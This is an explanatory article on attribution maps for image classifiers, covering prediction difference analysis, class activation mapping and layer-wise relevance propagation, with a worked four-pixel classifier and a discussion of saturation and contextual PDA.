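# Prediction difference analysis, class activation mapping and layer-wise relevance propagation for image classifiers

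## What an attribution map is, and a small classifier to test it on

An attribution map is an array of numbers that measures how much each part of one input counted for or against one output of a model. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or patches of a picture, and the output belongs to one class, such as "cockatoo". People usually view the array as a heatmap laid over the picture. Prediction difference analysis (PDA), class activation mapping (CAM) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are three ways to compute such maps for a trained network.

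PDA is the oldest of the three methods. *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances* (Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko, 2008) proposed it for classifiers in general, and *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to deep image networks. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of the many methods that grew out of CAM, dates it to its formal publication in 2016.

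People often draw attribution maps to catch a classifier that reaches the right answer from the wrong evidence. Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of polar bears that always appear in pictures with snow or ice. A network trained on such pictures may detect the snow instead of the bear, and a map with high values on the snow would reveal this. The map would not show, for example, whether the colour or the texture of the snow mattered, and Eshghi and colleagues caution that a heatmap does not completely explain a network.

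### From pixels to a class probability

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A greyscale picture has one number per pixel, its brightness, and a colour picture has three. The handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset measure 28 × 28 pixels, so a network that classifies them maps 784 numbers to one of ten digits. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a single pixel gives no useful clue to a model's decision, although the model computes that decision from pixels.

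A convolutional neural network processes the pixel grid with filters, which are small sets of weights. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels it covers by its weights and adds up the products. It uses the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to one anywhere in the image. The results form a new grid, called the filter's feature map. Deeper layers apply more filters to the feature maps of the previous layer. The receptive field of a value in a feature map is the region of the image that can influence it. In the first layer, this region is the size of the filter. It grows with depth because each later filter combines neighbouring values that already cover several pixels each.

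After the weighted sum, most such networks apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative values to 0. Without a step of this kind, all the layers together would amount to one large weighted sum of the pixels, and explaining the result would require no special method. As Mumuni and Mumuni describe, the sign of a feature's coefficient in a linear model gives the direction of its influence and the size gives the strength. With ReLU, whether a pixel has any effect on a unit's output depends on the unit's other input pixels, since they may push the sum below zero.

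The network then turns its last feature maps into one number per class. Global average pooling reduces each feature map to a single number by averaging or summing over its positions. The sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, the number of positions, which the next layer's weights can absorb. Zhou and colleagues call the operation an average but write it as a sum. For each class, a final layer multiplies the pooled numbers by that class's weights and adds the products to get the class score, or logit, which can be any real number. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each score. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0 because it had little or no effect on classification performance.

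Finally, the softmax function converts the scores into class probabilities. The probability of class c is

p(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(r)),

where S(c) is the score of class c and the sum runs over all classes r. The probabilities are positive and sum to 1. Adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between scores.

### Gradients

Many attribution methods rely on the gradient of an output with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the output would change if that pixel rose by a tiny amount and the others stayed fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all these rates in a single pass from the output back to the input. During this pass, each ReLU multiplies the rate by 1 if its input was positive and by 0 if its input was negative.

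A gradient measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a linear forecast of a person's capital from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, however much money is in either. If the person put nothing into the second, all of the capital comes from the first, but the gradient is still larger for the second. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) makes the similar point that high sensitivity or strong activation in a region of an image does not establish that the region is sufficient evidence for the prediction.

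### Score or probability

A map can explain either a class's score or its probability, and the two maps can look quite different. The score depends only on the evidence for and against that class, while the probability can also fall because another class's score rose. *ECSEL* (2026), which presents a classifier built from equations, uses the softmax formula to show that a small increase in a feature raises a class's probability exactly when the change in that class's score is greater than the average change across all classes, with each class weighted by its probability.

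Zintgraf and colleagues compared the two targets, score and probability, on AlexNet, an image network with 1,000 classes. For a picture of an elephant, the top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for their scores looked alike, since similar features identify every kind. The maps for their probabilities differed, and the ears stood out as the feature that decided between the kinds. The comparison covers only a handful of pictures and doesn't measure the effect, but the effect follows from the softmax formula. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), which re-examines an earlier method for contrasting classes, likewise found that starting from the softmax output helps by showing the contrast with other classes.

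Researchers have not settled on whether to explain the class score or the probability. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution for the score, while *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, allows either. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses probabilities for CAM-based methods and scores for gradient-based ones, and reports that the gap between the two targets shrinks as the number of classes grows. Anyone comparing two maps should therefore first check that both explain the same output.

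### The map and its sign

A network takes input features x1, …, xN and produces one output per class. For one of those outputs, an attribution method assigns each feature xi a number Ri. Ancona and colleagues call these numbers an attribution map when they are arranged like the input. Their maps show features that raise the output in red and features that suppress it in blue. Some methods produce a coarser grid, which the user enlarges to the size of the image.

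A positive value marks evidence for one particular class, and a negative value marks evidence against that same class. A value near zero means that the part made little difference. In an example from Zintgraf and colleagues, the network GoogLeNet correctly recognises a cockatoo. The map shows the bird's face in red, as evidence for the cockatoo class, and parts of its body in blue, as evidence against it. The researchers explain that the network probably took the body as evidence for its second choice, a white wolf.

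Some methods can only produce maps without negative values. One early method takes the absolute value of the gradient, and Ancona and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. A reader who sees only positive values in a map needs to know whether the method could have produced negative ones.

### Three questions about one prediction

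PDA estimates how the prediction would change if the classifier did not know part of the image. An ordinary image network needs a value for every pixel, so PDA replaces a patch with plausible alternatives, runs the network again and compares the predictions. A part of the image gets a positive value if losing it lowers the network's confidence in the class, and a negative value if losing it raises that confidence. PDA is a perturbation method, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes such methods as treating the network as a black box and measuring how its output responds to altered inputs. The user needs no access to weights or feature maps.

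CAM computes how much each position in the last convolutional layer contributes to the class score. Pooling sums over positions, and the score is a weighted sum of the pooled values, so the score splits exactly into one share per position. The method requires a network that ends with this pooling and weighted sum. Its map is as coarse as the last feature maps, and each position is linked to particular pixels only through its receptive field.

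LRP passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons of each layer and finally among the pixels. The share that a neuron or pixel receives is its relevance. Bach and colleagues require the total relevance to stay the same from each layer to the next, a property known as conservation, so that the relevances of the pixels sum to the output. They define LRP by such constraints rather than by a single algorithm, so several propagation rules can satisfy the definition and can give different maps of the same prediction.

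Since the questions differ, two maps can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey show this with the function f = x1·x2 at the point where both inputs equal 1. Compared with a reference point where both are 0, the output has risen from 0 to 1. Changing only one input would have left it at 0, and a symmetric method gives each input 1/2. Compared with a reference point where x1 is already 1 and x2 is 0, only x2 has changed, so it gets all the credit. The function and the prediction are the same in both cases. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method rests on assumptions and that a map has meaning only together with them.

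### The worked classifier

It is hard to tell a poor map from a faithful map of a strange decision on a real network. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, shows a photograph of a dog behind a copy of the book, which the network VGG-16 labels "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Two gradient-based methods highlight the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM, a descendant of CAM, highlights only the area of the book. That map may be wrong, or the network may have used the book, and there is no known correct map to compare it with. A classifier small enough to compute by hand makes this easier to judge, because every step from the pixels to the prediction is visible.

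The image is a strip of four pixels, x = (2, 0, 1, 2), where a higher number means a brighter pixel. The network has two filters, each two pixels wide. They look at pixels 1 and 2 (the left position) and then at pixels 3 and 4 (the right position), without overlap. If a and b are the two pixels in view, the filters compute

f1 = ReLU(a + b) and f2 = ReLU(a − b).

Filter f1 responds to brightness. Filter f2 responds to an edge where the strip goes from bright to dark, and gives 0 where the strip gets brighter from left to right.

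| Step | Left position | Right position |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in view (a, b) | (2, 0) | (1, 2) |
| a + b | 2 | 3 |
| f1 = ReLU(a + b) | 2 | 3 |
| a − b | 2 | −1 |
| f2 = ReLU(a − b) | 2 | 0 |

The two feature maps are therefore f1 = (2, 3) and f2 = (2, 0). ReLU changes only the right position of f2, where it turns −1 into 0. A tiny change to pixel 3 or pixel 4 would leave that 0 unchanged, so the gradient of this activation is 0.

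Sum pooling adds up each feature map:

F1 = 2 + 3 = 5 and F2 = 2 + 0 = 2.

There are two classes and no biases. Class A has the weights (1, 1) and class B has the weights (1, −1), which gives the scores

S(A) = 1·5 + 1·2 = 7 and S(B) = 1·5 − 1·2 = 3.

The softmax then gives p(A) = exp(7) / (exp(7) + exp(3)) = 1096.6 / 1116.7 = 0.982 and p(B) = 0.018, so the classifier predicts A.

Zhou and colleagues tested CAM on larger networks that end in the same sequence of steps, with 1,024 feature maps of 13 × 13 or 14 × 14 positions and 1,000 classes. The small classifier has two feature maps of two positions each, so an attribution map has two values at the last convolutional layer and four at the pixels.

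The choice between score and probability matters even in this tiny network. F1 has the same weight in both class scores, so it cancels from their difference, S(A) − S(B) = 2·F2 = 4. With two classes, the softmax depends only on that difference, and p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4)) = 0.982 again. Brightness contributes 5 of the 7 points in class A's score but does not affect its probability as long as F2 stays the same.

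## Computing a prediction difference map

Zintgraf and colleagues review three strategies, proposed by Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko, for obtaining a prediction with one part of the image unknown. The first is to label the part as unknown, but few classifiers accept such a label, and image networks have no pixel value that means unknown, since even 0 stands for black. The second is to retrain the classifier without the part, but a deep network would need a separate training run for every patch on the map. The third, the only one that suits images, leaves the network unchanged. It replaces the part with other possible values, called the fill, and averages the resulting predictions.

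*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists 26 other methods that simulate a removal. They differ in how they remove features, which output they examine and how they summarize the effect. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, had earlier slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class. Their result depends on the shade of grey, whereas PDA averages over many fills.

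### Averaging over the possible values

Let x∖i stand for all the features of an image x except feature i. The probability of class c with feature i unknown is

p(c | x∖i) = Σ p(xi = v | x∖i) · p(c | x∖i, xi = v),

where the sum runs over all values v that the feature could take. The last factor is the network's ordinary output for the image with v filled in. The factor before it weights this output by the probability of v, given the rest of the image. Statisticians call this operation marginalization.

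The weights are difficult to compute. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and no one can write down the distribution of one of them given all the others. Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko therefore assumed that the features are independent. The weight of v is then p(xi = v), which one can estimate by counting how often xi equals v in the data.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, point out that the formula also requires a well-calibrated classifier, one whose outputs can be treated as true probabilities. When such a classifier gives images an 80% probability of belonging to a class, about 80% of them do. Blücher and colleagues calibrate a network by multiplying all its class scores by the same constant before the softmax, which changes the network's confidence but not the ranking of the classes.

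### Weight of evidence

There are several ways to compare the two probabilities. Zintgraf and colleagues use the weight of evidence, one of the measures that Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko proposed. It works with odds, where odds(c) = p(c) / (1 − p(c)), and equals

WE = log2 odds(c | x) − log2 odds(c | x∖i).

Weights are measured in bits, and each bit corresponds to a doubling of the odds. The sign of a weight shows whether the evidence is for the class (positive) or against it (negative).

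The term "weight of evidence" comes from statistics. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) defines the weight of evidence e for a hypothesis h as log(P(e | h) / P(e | not h)). By Bayes' rule, this is how much e changes the log-odds of h. For an image, h is the class and e is the content of one patch, given the rest of the image. A weight of 3 bits means that, among images with the same surroundings, this content is 8 times as likely in images of the class as in others. This interpretation holds only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate and the average weights the fills correctly.

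Log-odds become infinite when a probability reaches 0 or 1. To prevent this, Zintgraf and colleagues apply the Laplace correction, which replaces p with (pN + 1) / (N + K), where N is the number of training images and K the number of classes. The correction's effect shrinks as N grows. With a million training images and 1,000 classes, the corrected log-odds can range from about −20 to 10 bits. Users can set N by hand in the R package that *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models* documents.

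*Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) instead subtracts one probability from the other. Blücher and colleagues subtract their logarithms, log2 p(c | x) − log2 p(c | x∖i). They argue that a measure of the interaction between two features should be zero if the features do not interact in the classifier, and they show that differences of log-probabilities can meet this condition while differences of probabilities or log-odds do not. These measures all give a value the same sign, because they all rise with the probability, but its size can differ considerably.

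### The small classifier, pixel by pixel

The four-pixel classifier is small enough to try every fill. Suppose each pixel is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, regardless of its neighbours. The image is (2, 0, 1, 2), with S(A) = 7 and p(A) = 0.982. The table shows the results of setting one pixel at a time to each of the three values while the others stay fixed. It leaves out the Laplace correction because the classifier has no training set.

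| Pixel and its value | S(A) with fill 0, 1, 2 | 7 minus average S(A) | p(A) with fill 0, 1, 2 | Average p(A) | Weight of evidence for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 = 2 | 3, 5, 7 | 2 | 0.500, 0.881, 0.982 | 0.788 | 3.88 bits |
| Pixel 2 = 0 | 7, 7, 7 | 0 | 0.982, 0.881, 0.500 | 0.788 | 3.88 bits |
| Pixel 3 = 1 | 6, 7, 8 | 0 | 0.982, 0.982, 0.982 | 0.982 | 0 bits |
| Pixel 4 = 2 | 6, 6, 7 | 2/3 | 0.998, 0.982, 0.982 | 0.987 | −0.50 bits |

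For pixel 1, the odds of A are 0.982 / 0.018 = 54.6 with the pixel known and 0.788 / 0.212 = 3.71 with it unknown. The base-2 logarithms are 5.77 and 1.89. Their difference is 3.88 bits, which means that knowing pixel 1 makes the odds of A almost 15 times as high.

The map for class A's score is therefore (2, 0, 0, 2/3), and the map for its weight of evidence is (3.88, 3.88, 0, −0.50). Pixel 2 is black, and its value is nonzero only in the second map because it supports A by keeping class B's score low. Brightening it raises filter f1's output and lowers filter f2's by the same amount, because f1 adds pixels 1 and 2 and f2 subtracts pixel 2 from pixel 1. Class A's score adds f1 and f2, so it stays at 7. Class B's score subtracts f2 from f1, so it rises from 3 to 5 and then to 7, and A's probability falls to 0.5.

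Pixel 4 is positive in the score map and negative in the weight-of-evidence map. Its brightness contributes to f1, and the score of A drops to 6 when the pixel is darker. But f1 contributes equally to both classes, so only f2 can change the probability. If pixel 4 were 0, the right half of the strip would contain a new bright-to-dark edge, f2 would respond to it, and A would become more likely. The bright pixel prevents this, so it is weak evidence against A.

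Pixel 3 has a value of 0 in the score map even though the score depends on it. Its brightness of 1 is the average of the three fills, so the gains and losses cancel. A zero in a prediction difference map can therefore mean either that a feature has no effect or that its actual value has the same effect as a typical one.

The score differences add up to 2⅔, not the score of 7. Unlike LRP relevances, PDA values do not have to sum to the prediction. Blücher and colleagues regard this as an advantage because features often act together, and a method that forces its values to sum to the prediction must obscure these interactions.

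The choice of measure matters most when the network is nearly certain. When pixel 4 is unknown, the probability of A rises from 0.982 to 0.987. Measured as a difference of probabilities or log-probabilities, the effect of pixel 4 is about a fortieth of that of pixel 1. Measured as weight of evidence, it is about an eighth, because log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1. Calibration matters for a similar reason. If both class scores were half as large, the classifier would still predict A, but the weight of evidence of pixel 1 would fall from 3.88 to 1.64 bits.

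### From pixels to patches

Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko removed one feature at a time. Zintgraf and colleagues expected a deep network to be fairly robust to the loss of a single pixel, so they remove square patches instead. They also replace the assumption of independent pixels with a model of how a patch depends on its surroundings. Their algorithm needs a patch width k, a larger width l, a number of samples S and a class c:

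1. Run the network on the intact image to get p(c | x).
2. Choose a patch of k × k pixels and place a larger patch of l × l pixels around it.
3. Draw new content for the inner patch that fits the ring of pixels between the two squares, and run the network on the altered image. Do this S times.
4. Average the S probabilities to get the prediction with the patch unknown.
5. Compute the weight of evidence and add it to every pixel in the inner patch.
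6. Move the patch by one pixel and repeat, until it has visited every position in the image.
7. Divide each pixel's total by the number of patches that contained it.

The researchers' code, *DeepVis PredDiff*, uses k = 10, l = 14 and S = 10 by default. It removes all three colour channels of a patch together, so the map has one value per pixel.

The algorithm averages the probabilities before it takes the logarithm, as the marginalization formula requires. Averaging the log-odds instead would give pixel 1 in the small classifier a weight of 2.89 bits rather than 3.88.

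With k = 10, a pixel well inside the image lies in 100 different patches, and its value is the average of their weights. These patches reach up to 9 pixels away in each direction, so the value also reflects the pixel's neighbours. This makes the map smooth but blurs its details. A pixel in the corner lies in only one patch, so its value is based on 10 altered images.

The effect of a patch cannot be calculated from the separate effects of its pixels. When pixels 1 and 2 of the small classifier are both unknown, the average probability of A over the nine possible pairs of values is 0.638, and the weight of evidence is 4.95 bits. The two separate weights add up to 7.76 bits. The joint weight is smaller because both pixels belong to the same edge, and losing either one already destroys much of it.

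### Marginal and conditional sampling

Marginal sampling draws the fill without regard to the surrounding pixels. Zintgraf and colleagues do this by copying the patch at the same location in another image. Conditional sampling draws a fill that fits the surroundings. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a red pixel in a clear blue sky. Red may be common in photographs overall, but is very unlikely in that spot.

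Two simplifications make conditional sampling feasible. A pixel depends mostly on a small neighbourhood, so the model only needs to cover the l × l patch. The relation between a pixel and its neighbours is also roughly the same everywhere in a natural image, so one model works for all positions. The researchers used a multivariate normal distribution, whose parameters are an average for each value in the patch and a covariance for each pair of values. They estimated these from around 25,000 patches of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

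With k = 10 and l = 14, the large patch holds 588 numbers, of which 300 belong to the inner patch u and 288 to the ring r. If μ denotes the averages and C the covariances, the standard formula for a normal distribution gives the fill the mean

μ(u) + C(u,r) C(r,r)⁻¹ (r − μ(r)).

The formula starts from the average patch and shifts it according to how the actual ring differs from the average ring. For example, a brighter than average ring usually leads to a brighter fill. The shifted patch is the mean of the samples, which vary less where the ring largely determines the pixels inside it.

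Under conditional sampling, a patch gets a large value only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. If the patch can be predicted from the ring around it, the fills resemble the original, and the prediction hardly changes. Suppose that in the small classifier's data, pixel 1 were always 2 when pixel 2 was 0. Conditional sampling would then put the 2 back every time, and the weight of pixel 1 would drop from 3.88 bits to 0, even though the classifier would still use pixel 1 exactly as before.

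Researchers disagree on whether marginal or conditional sampling is better. Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional sampling agrees with the axioms of probability. Blücher and colleagues add that marginal sampling creates inputs unlike any real data, which makes the resulting values less trustworthy. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) keeps marginal sampling as the default for tabular data. In a synthetic test with correlated features, marginal sampling recovered the true pair of features more accurately. On real tables, switching to conditional sampling changed the feature rankings moderately. The paper's explanation is that marginal sampling describes how the model responds to a changed feature, while conditional sampling describes effects within the distribution of the data. It recommends reporting both when features are strongly correlated.

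Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so this advice seems to apply to images too. Zintgraf and colleagues compared marginal and conditional sampling on GoogLeNet, using correctly classified pictures of an ostrich and a saxophone. The conditional maps concentrated more on the object. The marginal maps also gave high values to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours, most visibly in the saxophone picture. They preferred the more focused maps and used conditional sampling from then on. A more focused map is easier to read, but the comparison doesn't show that the network relied less on the predictable pixels.

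### Patch size and number of samples

Zintgraf and colleagues varied the patch size k on AlexNet, keeping l = k + 4. They were surprised to find that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect on the prediction. The signs in these single-pixel maps were hard to interpret, and larger patches showed more clearly which regions counted for or against the class. Very large patches made the map blurry. They found k = 10 to be a good compromise for ImageNet images.

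Single-pixel maps tend to highlight the outlines of objects. In the 2016 version, Zintgraf and colleagues computed maps with k = 1 and l = 5 and marked the 5% of pixels with the largest absolute values. These pixels lay mostly on outlines, whereas the top pixels of a gradient map lay mostly on the objects themselves. Conditional sampling probably contributes to the emphasis on outlines, since a pixel on an outline is harder to predict than one in the middle of a uniform surface.

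For S independent samples, the random error of the average is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by √S. If the probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 across fills, 10 samples give an error of about 0.03. The 2016 version used 20 samples, and the researchers later reduced this to 10 because more samples made no significant difference. Blücher and colleagues suggest computing a confidence interval for each value by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing new sets from the existing samples and recording how much the result varies.

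### The cost of a map

A patch of width k fits into n − k + 1 positions along each side of an n × n image. The network runs S times per position, so a map requires

S(n − k + 1)²

forward passes, plus one for the intact image. For n = 224, k = 10 and S = 10, this is 10 × 215² = 462,250, or about 462,000 passes. Seo, Oh and Oh (2018), in *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks*, give the cost as S·n², or about 502,000 passes for the same image, because they count one patch for every pixel.

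Zintgraf and colleagues needed an average of 20 minutes on a graphics processor to compute a map for AlexNet, 30 minutes for GoogLeNet and 70 minutes for VGG, a network with 16 layers of weights. The VGG time works out to about 9 milliseconds per altered image. The 2016 version had taken 30 minutes, 1 hour and 5 hours, respectively. A gradient map needs a single backward pass.

Halving the number of samples halves the computation. Enlarging the patch hardly helps, since k = 20 still requires about 420,000 passes. The code can also use non-overlapping patches. This would reduce the number of passes to roughly 5,000, but every pixel in a patch would then get the same value, and the map would consist of blocks.

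PDA still takes little computation compared with exact Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features. Blücher and colleagues note that the computation for Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of features, while for PDA it grows in proportion to the number of features times the number of samples.

### Class scores and hidden units

The weight of evidence needs a probability, but a class score can be any number. For outputs of this kind, Zintgraf and colleagues use the activation difference. If z is the output and h∖i stands for the inputs without feature i, it is

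AD = g(z | h) − g(z | h∖i),

where g(z | h) is the actual value of z and g(z | h∖i) is its average over the fills. The score map (2, 0, 0, 2/3) of the small classifier consists of activation differences, and so do the maps for the three elephant scores on AlexNet. In the elephant maps for the probabilities, evidence that the three classes share largely cancels, as brightness does in the small classifier.

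The activation difference also works for units inside the network. In the small classifier, filter f2 has an activation of 0 at the right position. Setting pixel 4 to 0, 1 and 2 gives activations of 1, 0 and 0, which average 1/3. The activation difference is therefore −1/3, so the brightness of pixel 4 suppresses this unit. The unit's gradient is 0 and does not show this effect.

Zintgraf and colleagues mapped hidden units in three layers of GoogLeNet. They computed a prediction difference map for every unit in a feature map and averaged these to see what the whole feature map responds to. For a picture of a tabby cat, the first layer responded to simple patterns such as edges, and a middle layer to features such as parts of the face. In the last convolutional layer, only a few feature maps were active, which the researchers took as a sign of specialization. Across several pictures, one feature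 map in the middle layer responded mostly to the eyes of animals and another mostly to the background.

### Maps of natural pictures

Besides the cockatoo, Zintgraf and colleagues analysed a picture of a balloon and compared the maps from all three networks. AlexNet seemed to rely more on the sky around the balloon, which the researchers thought might be due to its simpler architecture. On VGG, the basket had by far the highest values. VGG's second choice was a parachute, so the researchers presumed that it had learned to distinguish a balloon from a parachute by the square basket, since a parachute carries a person instead. They report no test of this, but one could check whether removing the basket raises the probability of the parachute class.

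In the 2016 version's tabby cat picture, GoogLeNet's map marked an ear as strong evidence for the class and large parts of the face as evidence against it, perhaps because the face looked more like another kind of cat. In the same version, a penguin's head was evidence for the penguin class on VGG but against it on AlexNet.

Zintgraf and colleagues evaluated the method in these experiments by eye, with no correct maps for comparison. They chose most of the pictures from a small set to show a range of behaviour, and they describe them as quite representative. They also published maps for 34 randomly chosen images next to gradient maps, which reduces the concern about selective reporting. A plausible map still does not prove that the network used the marked regions, and the fills can make a map misleading if they look unnatural or leave enough other evidence in place.

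### Maps of brain scans

Zintgraf and colleagues also applied PDA to magnetic resonance images of the brain from 100 HIV patients and 70 healthy people. The scans measured fractional anisotropy, which is sensitive to microscopic tissue damage. The researchers expected it to be lower in patients on average. Each scan had 91 × 109 × 91 = 902,629 voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. The classifier was a logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum of its inputs and turns it into a probability. The researchers trained it on 12 slices per scan and on equal numbers of patients and healthy people. Its accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation was 69.3%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

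One map took about half an hour on an ordinary processor, with k = 3 and l = 7. In a brain scan, unlike a photograph, a voxel's typical value depends on its location. The researchers therefore tried dividing the scan into a 20 × 20 × 20 grid and sampling replacement values based on the grid cell, which made the maps slightly easier to interpret.

They compared the maps with a common practice in neuroscience, which is to plot the weights of the classifier. The weights looked noisier, and they are the same for every patient. A short calculation shows how PDA differs. For a weighted sum S = Σ wj·xj, replacing voxel i with fills that have the average mi changes the sum by

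wi·(xi − mi)

on average. A voxel with a large weight thus gets a value near 0 if it looks as expected, and a large value if it is unusual for its place. The weight of evidence is not exactly this difference, because it averages probabilities, but it follows the same pattern when the effects are small. Blücher and colleagues show that for a linear model with independent features, PDA values of this kind are the same as Shapley values.

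The maps for HIV patients and healthy people showed visibly different patterns. Zintgraf and colleagues displayed only voxels whose absolute value exceeded 15% of the maximum. They present the study as a demonstration and claim no medical validity. The classifier was wrong in about 3 of 10 cases, so a map may show what it relies on without showing where the disease affects the brain. The researchers assume that a better classifier would produce maps closer to the true difference between the groups, and they consider one necessary for clinical use.

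## Where prediction difference maps go wrong, and the repairs

### Saturation

A prediction difference map can give values near zero to an object that the network clearly recognises. The usual cause is saturation. The image contains several pieces of evidence, each sufficient for the prediction, so the prediction barely changes when PDA removes one of them.

In *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, Gu and Tresp illustrate this with three features that can each be 0 or 1 and a classifier that outputs p(c | x) = max(x1, x2, x3). For the input (1, 1, 0), the output is 1. If either feature 1 or feature 2 is unknown, the other keeps the output at 1. The output also stays at 1 if feature 3 is unknown. PDA therefore gives the values (0, 0, 0), although features 1 and 2 both support the class.

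Gu and Tresp looked for the same effect in five image networks. They took a picture of two zebras and cut a head out of one copy and parts of a body out of two others. The table shows the probability of the zebra class.

| Network | Intact | Head removed | Body part removed | Other body part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| VGG16 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
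| Inception V3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| ResNet | 0.9985 | 0.9987 | 0.9975 | 0.9987 |
| DenseNet | 0.9805 | 0.9711 | 0.9900 | 0.9873 |

The stripes that remain are enough for every network. Filling the gaps with noise led to the same conclusion.

Gu and Tresp subtract probabilities, which makes the effect look more extreme than weight of evidence would. The drop from 0.9999 to 0.9995 on VGG16 is only 0.0004, but it cuts the odds to about a fifth, a loss of roughly 2.3 bits. On DenseNet, removing the first body part raises the probability from 0.9805 to 0.9900, so a map would show that part of the zebra as about 1 bit of evidence against the zebra class.

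Saturation can arise in the softmax or deeper in the network. The four-pixel classifier shows softmax saturation when its input is (2, 0, 2, 0), a strip with two bright-to-dark edges. The scores are then S(A) = 8 and S(B) = 0, and p(A) is 0.9997. With pixel 1 unknown, the average p(A) is still 0.993. The difference is 0.007, compared with 0.194 for the original strip, which has one edge. However, the weight of evidence for pixel 1 is 4.38 bits, slightly more than the 3.88 bits for the original strip. The network's scores still respond to the loss of an edge, and only the softmax flattens the response.

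Suppose the classifier kept the maximum of each feature map instead of the sum. One edge would give the same F2 as two, and removing any single pixel would leave F2 at 2. Every pixel would have a weight of 0 bits, and no other way of comparing the probabilities could recover the evidence. Deep networks seem to have this problem too. When Gu and Tresp removed the softmax and compared class scores, some networks, including Inception V3 and ResNet, remained saturated.

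Blücher and colleagues regard calibration as the natural remedy because it requires no change to PDA itself. Calibration lowers the confidence of an overconfident network, so the network's probabilities respond more strongly when PDA removes a part of the image. But calibration only rescales the class scores, so it cannot help if removing a part leaves those scores unchanged.

Saturation is easy to overlook in a heatmap because software usually scales the colours to the largest value. If the whole object has values near zero, a slight effect in the background can look like strong evidence. In one of Gu and Tresp's examples, PDA marked the grass around a tiger as relevant to the tiger class, and they suspect saturation as the cause. A user who sees such a map should check the unscaled values, then remove several parts of the object together to see whether the prediction falls.

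### Contextual PDA

Gu and Tresp's own remedy, contextual PDA, keeps one feature and removes all the others. The value of the context of feature i, meaning everything except that feature, is

R(∖i) = p(c | x) − p(c | xi),

where p(c | xi) is the prediction from feature i alone. Contextual PDA divides this value equally among the n − 1 features of the context. A feature's final value is the sum of the shares it receives from all the contexts it belongs to:

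r(i) = Σ R(∖j) / (n − 1), summed over all j other than i.

For the input (1, 1, 0), feature 1 alone gives a prediction of 1, so R(∖1) = 1 − 1 = 0. Likewise, R(∖2) = 0. Feature 3 alone gives a prediction of 0, so R(∖3) = 1. Each context has two members, which gives

r(1) = 0/2 + 1/2 = 0.5, r(2) = 0/2 + 1/2 = 0.5 and r(3) = 0/2 + 0/2 = 0.

The values (0.5, 0.5, 0) credit the two features that support the class. The calculation treats absent features as 0. If it averaged over their possible values, as PDA does, with 0 and 1 equally likely, the prediction from feature 3 alone would be 3/4 and the result would be (1/8, 1/8, 0), which ranks the features in the same order.

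Combining the two formulas shows that r(i) equals the prediction for the whole image minus the average prediction from each of the other features alone. Contextual PDA therefore ranks features by what the classifier predicts from each in isolation, as Gu and Tresp also note. With thousands of patches, the average hardly depends on which patch it leaves out, so all values of r(i) lie close together. They are useful for ranking the patches, but the size of a single value means little.

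Contextual PDA crops a square patch, enlarges it to the network's input size and classifies it. Gu and Tresp take the patch from the original photograph so that the enlarged version is less blurry. They found that patches 20 pixels wide worked well, and moved the patch 5 pixels at a time. A 224 × 224 pixel image then needs about 1,700 forward passes, one per patch, with no sampled fills.

On VGG16, contextual prediction difference analysis (PDA) took 42.68 seconds per map, and PDA took 86.62 minutes. LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs for many altered copies of an image, took 5.17 minutes. On a graphics processor, contextual PDA was about 120 times faster than PDA for all five networks. Gu and Tresp's formula gives a speed-up of 250 times for 10 samples and steps of 5 pixels.

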